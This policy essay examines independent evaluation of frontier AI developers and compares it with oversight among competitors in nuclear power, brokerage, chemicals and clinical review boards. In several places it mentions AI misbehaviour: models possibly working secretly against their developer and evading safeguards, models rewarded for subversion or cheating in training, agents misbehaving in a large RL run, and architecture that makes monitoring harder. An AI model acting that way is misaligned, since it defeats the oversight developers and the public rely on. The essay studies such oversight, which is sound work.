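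Other evaluators avoid the problem by refusing payment. METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would also use their own funding. It is unclear whether donors could pay for permanent teams at every frontier developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. A levy on all developers, distributed by an independent body, would weaken the financial link between each company and its assessor.

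### The dispute over publication

A company that pays its evaluators nothing can still influence them if it controls what they publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

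The companies were worried that evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. They discussed two precautions:

- Employees would observe the embedded team at work. This might deter theft, but it could also deter staff from telling an evaluator about a problem. METR later asked developers to allow private interviews.
- An evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. This is reasonable for individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, it would rule out comparisons between developers, and there are few experienced evaluators to go round.

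Evaluators can also take their own steps to protect secrets. METR (2026) describes automated alerts about new logins, regular reviews of who has access to what, and security audits at least once a year. Such measures work better against outsiders and careless staff than against an employee who remembers something useful and later joins a competitor.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval of the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

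Neither reply really contradicts the story. Anthropic wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a developer that can redact whatever it considers confidential has a good deal of control even without approving the full text. One contract that Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in business, but the information they cover seldom matters this much to the public.

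### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

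Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. This is a large improvement on the control Anthropic was reportedly seeking ten days earlier. The timing suggests that public pressure helped, although one source said the change came before Reuters published its story.

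Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

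A trial period makes sense for access, because Anthropic has to learn whether it can trust an evaluator with secrets. It is harder to justify for publication, because an evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to be lenient in the first report. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports by then. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, in October and November, of the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research.

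### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the first assessments:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run only, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
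| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

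Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and test four claims, among them that training did not reward models for subversion and that the models have not attempted it in internal use. A safety case for training would have to include these claims, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

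That last provision is useful because it makes a refusal visible. But OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and it can withhold information on grounds of security, practicality or intellectual property. Mother Jones adds that in many cases the company approves individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so its criticism isn't disinterested, but the terms it cites come largely from the companies' own announcements.

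thezvi welcomes the assessments and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This criticism seems fair. At Anthropic, METR has a continuing role and can examine the company's practices, whereas OpenAI has so far commissioned a set of separate studies. OpenAI calls them a first phase and plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

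Employees must also feel free to talk. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. The company told CNBC they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the remaining staff may well hesitate to show evaluators documents. A written list of what employees may share would help them and make legitimate disclosures harder to punish.

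### When risk information is also a trade secret

Evaluators often need the same information that a competitor would most like to have. To judge whether a reinforcement learning run will teach a model to cheat, an evaluator should see the tasks and how the developer scores them. A competitor could use the same tasks to train a better model. Test results on an unfinished model show how dangerous it may become and also how far ahead its developer is.

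Reuters reports that model architecture, the design of the network itself, is off limits to METR at Anthropic, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only redactions of certain details. The difference matters because architecture can affect safety. Mint notes, for example, that a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers, can make the model's behaviour harder to monitor. An evaluator who did not know that a model used this technique might trust the monitoring too much.

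One partial solution is to show evaluators more than they may publish. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR disclosed that it had seen five passages the company withheld from the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then all let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR says in the public version that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

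This shows that competitors will confide in the same outsider, at least for a pilot. They would be much less willing to confide in one another, so a joint review body would probably need its own staff to examine the evidence, with company representatives seeing only the conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the staff about anything left out.

An outside evaluator is harder to trust when it relies on developers to invite it back. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They were honest to disclose this, and there is no sign that they hid a major finding. But a developer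 can apply this pressure without requesting any changes. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to Fladgate, and the institute had no power to require it.

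## Nuclear plants, brokers, chemical makers and commercial review boards: oversight among competitors

Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's tests with few consequences. A US nuclear plant that turned away its industry's inspectors would struggle to get insurance, and a stockbroker that quit its industry's regulatory body would have to stop dealing with the public. Chemical companies have also tried to oversee one another, but at first they imposed almost no penalties. In medical research, companies choose and pay the commercial boards that review their trials.

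### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund, although no law required it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already checked whether plants followed its rules. INPO aims for excellence rather than compliance, so its evaluators can criticise a plant that has broken no rule.

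About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The industry helps develop those standards, but INPO makes the final decision, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The team briefs the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. The report and the grade stay confidential. This makes it easier for staff to be frank about their mistakes, but people who live near the plant cannot find out how it scored.

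INPO uses the grades to put pressure on chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where the chief executives see a ranking from best to worst, so those near the bottom are exposed to peers who understand what it means. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says its evaluations also work partly because a plant with a poor grade can pay more for insurance. If a plant does not improve, INPO can go to the company's board. According to the CSIS presentation, its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown.

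Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Even then, a company could resist for a long time. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but got its way only after the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and in 1988 the chairman and the president both left.

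INPO can also bring in the NRC. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study mainly of chemical companies, King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the NRC ordered a shutdown. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on INPO, Joseph Rees judged its self-regulation a surprising success and credited much of this to shared standards and peer pressure. But he also called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which a stubborn company had to keep in mind.

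The hostages of Rees's title are the plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must also contribute. The blogger Jack Devanney, a scathing critic of the NRC, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The financial tie is real, but he probably gives the Act too much credit for INPO's founding, since the industry had plenty of other reasons to act after Three Mile Island.

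US plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed it.

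INPO has lasted, and it helped the NRC prepare the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO's leaders explained their methods to a presidential commission (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that it might recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, count INPO's monitoring and incentives among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. They also warn that some methods cannot or should not be transferred from one industry to another.

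### Why utilities had less to fear from sharing

When the utilities founded INPO, most of them had a territory to themselves and charged prices set by a state commission, so a utility in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to maintain a pump without losing customers. Utilities also bought their reactors from a few manufacturers, so an evaluator from another plant was unlikely to learn a secret design. The evaluator learned mostly about training, maintenance and discipline, which made both plants safer without threatening either company's sales.

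Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers worldwide. Their engineers also design the models, so an evaluator would see trade secrets such as the training tasks. If AI developers adopted INPO's practice of borrowing staff from other members, an OpenAI engineer might spend two weeks watching Anthropic train a model, which neither company would be likely to accept.

Competition need not ruin such an arrangement once it exists. From the late 1990s, about half of US reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared reactors before and after these sales in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found that safety did not deteriorate and improved on some measures. But INPO was almost 20 years old by then, the NRC still regulated the reactors, and competing power companies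 all sell the same electricity. A reactor also earns nothing during an unexpected shutdown, so running it safely is often profitable, whereas an AI developer that delays a release for more testing may see a competitor launch first.

AI developers are also less certain to share the loss when one of them has an accident. A reactor accident would damage the whole nuclear industry, but customers who lose faith in one developer's model can quickly switch to another's. Developers would share the loss if an accident led to a law restricting all of them, or if they had to help pay for one another's accidents, as reactor operators do.

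### A private body that can close a broker

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees the US firms that buy and sell securities for customers, which compete directly with one another. It's a private, non-profit organisation that took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' main self-regulatory body merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The system goes back to a 1938 law. FINRA has become the model for the joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in 2026.

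Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms pay for most of its work. Its examiners inspect the firms and follow up complaints. If staff bring a case and it does not settle, a panel hears it, usually one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine or suspend firms and individual brokers, expel firms, and bar brokers from the business. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

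Expulsion from FINRA is a serious penalty because membership is compulsory, and an expelled broker has to stop serving the public. FINRA must also submit each rule change to the SEC, which usually publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. This makes it harder for larger members to write rules that mainly hurt smaller ones, though they can still lobby both organisations.

In June 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty to that date, ordering Robinhood, whose app had brought millions of inexperienced people into share trading, to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers. FINRA found that the firm had given customers false information, approved some unqualified customers for risky options trading, and failed to prevent long outages during the market turmoil of March 2020. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings. Even so, the company raised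 about $2 billion when it listed on the stock market in July 2021.

The evidence on individual brokers is less favorable. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register to follow every registered US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, which included settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found work in the industry within a year.

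A settled complaint does not prove that the adviser did anything wrong, and ending someone's career over one would be harsh. Still, a fivefold difference is large, and FINRA could have barred more of the repeat offenders. The employers are also at fault, since they could have checked the register when they hired. The register is also one of FINRA's strengths, because it makes this kind of study possible, and nobody could do a similar study of nuclear plants with INPO's grades.

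FINRA has also missed major fraud. The Stanford group sold about $7 billion of fake investments. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that staff had received several warnings about the group but had failed to pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that securities law covered the products. The SEC was also slow to act, although its examiners had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997, according to a later report by its inspector general. An authority above the industry's own body can correct a bad decision, but it may have the same weaknesses.

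The SEC's supervision also matters for FINRA's legal position. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought the Constitution probably bars a private organisation from putting a company out of business without the government reviewing the case first. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a private body in the United States needs close public supervision to use its strongest penalty.

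### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

Chemical companies faced a similar problem to the nuclear industry's after 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations tend to impose environmental codes in industries that the public thinks lack self-control or are inherently unsafe, a description that would fit AI quite well.

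In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to sign up to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and the handling of products, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

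Enforcement was just as gentle, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a form signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

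King and Lenox wanted to know whether members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. US law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers figures for 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large and owned about a third of the plants. The measure worked as follows:

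1. The researchers multiplied each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by a weight for toxicity and added them up. The weight was the inverse of the amount that legally counts as a reportable spill, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated the releases to be expected from a plant with a given number of employees. In their notation, expected releases are E* = α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the size of the plant.
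3. They subtracted the expected releases from the actual ones and standardised the difference. A positive result meant that the plant was dirtier than others of its size and type.
4. They averaged these scores over each company's plants, giving more weight to larger plants, and measured how much the average fell from one year to the next.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped. The industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half over the period, but the decline sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme.

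The researchers blame opportunism. A company with a poor record had the most to gain from the programme's good name, and without inspections it could join and then do little. Signing the same code also made careful and careless companies look alike, which took pressure off the careless ones. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Michael Lenox (2004) treats these as general dangers of self-regulation, along with free riding. A free-riding company benefits from the industry's better reputation while leaving others to improve it.

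King and Lenox add that the members were protecting the industry's reputation rather than the air and water. Fishermen who agree on catch limits need the fish, whereas a chemical company can restore its reputation with advertising. Similarly, members of an AI programme who mainly want to avoid regulation could satisfy the public with principles and a logo without changing their training practices.

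The study's statistical models explained only a small part of the differences in improvement, and didn't cover accidents or worker safety. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the researchers could not measure. For instance, if members reported their releases more honestly, they would have looked dirtier by comparison. But these problems would have to be large to hide a strong benefit, and the industry had promised an improvement that the public could see.

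The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, later made the programme stricter. When a student newspaper wrote about the research, industry representative Terry Yosie replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). Members then had to have independent auditors certify their management systems. Nick Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's evolution towards compulsory compliance and audits "remarkable", even if it had begun as a defence against regulation.

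Certification addresses the complaint that nobody checked, but only partly addresses the complaint about targets, because an auditor can confirm that a company sets and reviews goals even if they are unambitious. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before certification began, so their result does not apply to the certified programme. It applies quite well to voluntary commitments that AI developers assess for themselves.

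### Review boards that compete for customers

Unlike chemical companies, drug companies in the United States cannot opt out of review. An IRB must approve their trials on people, but a company can pay a commercial board to review a trial, and the boards compete for this business.

Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, tested the system between January 2008 and March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They gave the device features that federal guidance would class as a significant risk, then sent the plan for a human trial to three independent boards.

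Two boards rejected the trial. A member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the trial by seven votes to none, noting in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe". The board had relied on a false statement that the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had cleared the device. A search of the agency's online database would have shown no such clearance. The board also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan.

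The investigators also set up their own review board, with no medical expertise, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. Kutz presents this as a weakness in registration, but it also shows that at least some companies were attracted by speed and did not look closely at who was offering it.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often such approvals happen, and the investigators had chosen boards with relatively light paperwork. Coast IRB, the board that approved the device, received an FDA warning letter about five serious violations, soon closed, and had to find other boards for about 300 active trials, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

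Commercial review kept growing. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that independent boards, which do not belong to an institution that runs or sponsors research, make up only 2% of US boards. Yet their share of research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The figures for 2020 and 2021 may exaggerate the trend, because the pandemic disrupted work at universities and hospitals. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all the research in these figures. Both grew by buying smaller boards with the help of private equity investors.

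Nobody knows whether independent boards protect people better or worse than university boards. The government checks only whether boards follow the regulations, and it does so infrequently. The federal office that oversees publicly funded research aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds before 2022. The FDA found its most serious category of violation in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% overall. The most common serious failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which don't show whether a board's decisions were good.

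GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect research subjects, partly because no validated measure exists. A board that approves a dangerous trial can, by luck, end up with the same record as one that approves a safe trial. GAO asked the agencies to look for better measures, such as mock proposals or audits by other boards. The agencies met with experts but, according to GAO's follow-up record, had not adopted a new approach when GAO closed the recommendation.

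The FDA changed its inspections after finding that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to visit each independent board at least once every five years.

### The boards' defence

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told Congress that the investigation was illegal and harmful, and that no real client had ever defrauded the board (Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009)). Review boards are not set up to investigate fraud, and none of the three boards questioned the forged licence. But the other two rejected the trial because of what was in the plan, which Coast also had.

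The case for independent boards is stronger on the ordinary work of review. They often meet at least weekly and pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. In a small sample of boards that GAO questioned, two independent boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. Fast review can still be careful, and delays can keep patients waiting for a useful treatment.

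The boards also try to separate review from sales. Several told GAO that they bar members from owning shares in the company, keep business staff off the board and hide financial information from reviewers. These rules remove a member's personal reason to approve a trial, but the company still depends on repeat business from sponsors. GAO's experts saw no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions, though it is hard to tell without a good way to measure this.

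University boards have conflicts too, because their institutions want research money. In a 2015 survey cited by GAO, a quarter of the board members at academic institutions who reported conflicts of interest had voted on a study in which they had one. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that, after the fictitious trial, a representative of an organisation that accredits boards called it "very naïve" to think that only independent boards had problems. This fairly defends commercial boards against university ones, but it doesn't justify letting sponsors choose their reviewer. Accenture, which Anthropic chose and pays, has a similar reason to please its client.

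### Conditions for oversight among competitors

These four histories suggest that companies can oversee one another when they share the loss from one member's accident, cannot leave, face real penalties and answer to a higher authority. INPO comes closest to meeting all four conditions. FINRA largely lacks the first, since a fraud at one broker can send customers to another, but it makes up for this with legal powers. Members of the early Responsible Care program shared a reputation, but the program barely met the other three conditions. Four cases can't show which condition matters most, especially because the industries differ in many other ways.

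Members that share losses have a reason to care about the worst company among them, and legislation can make them share losses. Reactor operators share the cost of a major accident because Congress requires it, and a legislature could require frontier developers to contribute to a common fund for damage that any of their models causes. Each developer would then have a financial reason to ask how its competitors run their experiments. The contributions would need to be large, since these companies can easily absorb a small loss.

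Compulsory membership must mean membership of a particular body. A drug trial must be reviewed, but the sponsor can choose another board, so strict boards risk losing business to lenient ones. FINRA has no competing body, and INPO's position is almost as strong because of insurance. A body that several AI developers join voluntarily would have trouble as soon as a member preferred leaving to postponing a launch.

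Penalties need to hurt, but they can take forms other than fines. INPO's ranking appeals to chief executives' pride and its grades affect their insurance bills, so it can respond to a weakness before anyone has broken a rule. Publicity would be a harsher penalty, but staff might become less frank if they expected it. Expulsion is of little use unless the member loses something that matters, and a company expelled from the chemical association would have lost only its membership. For AI developers, the equivalent of a broker's licence to trade might be insurance, government contracts or access to large amounts of computing power, all of which depend on people outside the self-governing body.

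King and Lenox argue that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who have no competitive reason to be unfair and know enough to tell a good company from a bad one. Competition law also limits how far a trade association can punish its own members. The NRC could close a plant when INPO's criticism was not enough, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. Commercial review boards also answer to an outside authority, but for years it rarely visited them, and it still has no good way to judge their decisions.

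## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

AI developers already have a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has little more power over its members than the chemical industry's association had in 1990. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum has funded safety research, published reports on how to test models, and arranged for members to warn one another about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not inspect its members or decide whether their experiments should go ahead. In 2026 three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, began planning a stronger body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

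### From a public body to a private one

The companies first looked to government. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* called for a lasting US framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. In July Demis Hassabis, who was still running Google DeepMind, published an essay on the subject. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, counts him among the supporters of a US standards body. CEPA also complained that so many governments and international organisations were writing AI standards that they were producing "a cacophony rather than solutions".

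Meanwhile Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were privately discussing a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the first discussions to before 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it he proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every company, joint work by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and American coordination with China on safety while export controls stayed in place. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

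Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted the federal government to oversee the proposed authority. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

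The plan's opponents had a good deal of leverage because there could be no consensus without them. A private body, however, can be set up without anyone's permission. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

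### Still a plan in December

In October a news aggregator reported that the authority had launched, but none of the three companies seems to have announced a launch by early December. OpenAI's statement of 15 September is still the strongest evidence that the project exists. Nearly everything known about the design comes from the report of 24 September, which relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets repeated that report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Stan noted that her publication had not verified the report.

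A later OpenAI publication also suggests that the authority had not started work. On 30 November the company published what it called a starting point for shared safety standards. It did not say who would check that developers met them, though the authority would have been the obvious choice if it had been operating.

### What it would do, and to which experiments

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account in English of the authority's reported functions. 李 adds that the authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Most of these functions concern models nearly ready for customers. The right-hand column below is inferred from these descriptions because the companies have not published any rules.

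| Reported function | Would it cover releases? | Would it cover training runs and internal experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Support outside organisations that test models before deployment | Yes | Not unless "deployment" includes use inside the company |
| Write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents | Yes | Probably, but only after something has gone wrong |
| Define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice | Yes | Only where a developer has made commitments about them |
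| Set qualifications for independent auditors | Yes | Only if developers let the auditors examine them |
| Decide which models need evaluation | Yes | Only if the criteria include unfinished models and research prototypes |
| Test models itself (still under debate) | Yes | Only if developers hand over unfinished models |

Incident reporting could have helped in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had shared what one of its teams saw its agents doing in May, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments two months earlier. But the warning didn't get through even inside OpenAI, so a reporting rule would have to cover near misses and specify which employee must report them.

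The Authority's work on voluntary commitments might affect research inside the laboratory more than its other work. OpenAI's safety framework already requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and a common definition of adequate safeguards would make compliance easier to check. But a developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, and nothing in the Authority's reported design would have prevented that.

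Developers will need auditors whether or not the authority opens, because Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's summary of the emerging rules in *United States*. Shared qualifications for auditors could keep out firms that know nothing about AI, but they would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient qualified auditor. Commercial review boards in medicine have the same problem. The authority could address this by assigning auditors to developers, but the reports mention only qualifications.

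The working group has not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want additional evaluations. These would be useful if the authority tested models that CAISI never sees, such as research prototypes. If it only repeated tests on finished models, developers would have a second set of results, but there would still be no outside check on the experiments that caused trouble in July.

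No account of the plan gives the authority the power to approve or refuse an experiment, and the companies have not said what it could do to a member that ignored its standards. They modelled it on FINRA but without compulsory membership, so a developer could leave and go on selling its models. They also dropped oversight by the federal government, which is FINRA's other main support.

### Leaders and members

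Judging by the names under discussion, the companies want to reassure both political parties. For chief executive, the working group considered Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist, were on a shortlist for chair. According to 李, the group had not yet approached some of the people on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

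Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates models at Anthropic and OpenAI and might need the authority's accreditation. The reason to ask them is that both know the subject very well. They could still advise on general testing methods if they stayed out of decisions about OpenAI or about METR's qualifications.

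Membership is even less settled. The group does not expect its first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Starting with three companies is reasonable because they can agree faster than ten could. But the members would bear costs that Meta avoids, and any of them could cite Meta as a reason to leave.

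### Objections from both sides

Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to new competitors, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has reportedly used the word "cartel". The three founders would help decide what counts as a frontier model and what evidence its developer must produce. A company with thousands of employees can pay for months of testing more easily than a start-up can, and a developer that publishes its model for download cannot monitor everyone who uses it.

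The worry is reasonable even if the founders mean well, because people who write a standard usually start from their own practices. A rival with a different but equally safe method may then fail it. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman warned in September against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, but also backed independent auditors and shared standards. To satisfy both aims, the authority would need to give smaller developers a say in the standards before applying them.

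Other critics think the plan is too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the critics of industry self-policing. 李 reports a more cynical view from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding an organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. Google's short-lived 2019 council fits that description.

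In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body. An American industry group has no power over a developer in China, and its members could always cite Chinese competition when a standard became expensive. An international body could in principle cover both countries, but governments would have to agree on its powers and let its inspectors in. The two proposals are compatible, and a private body could probably start sooner.

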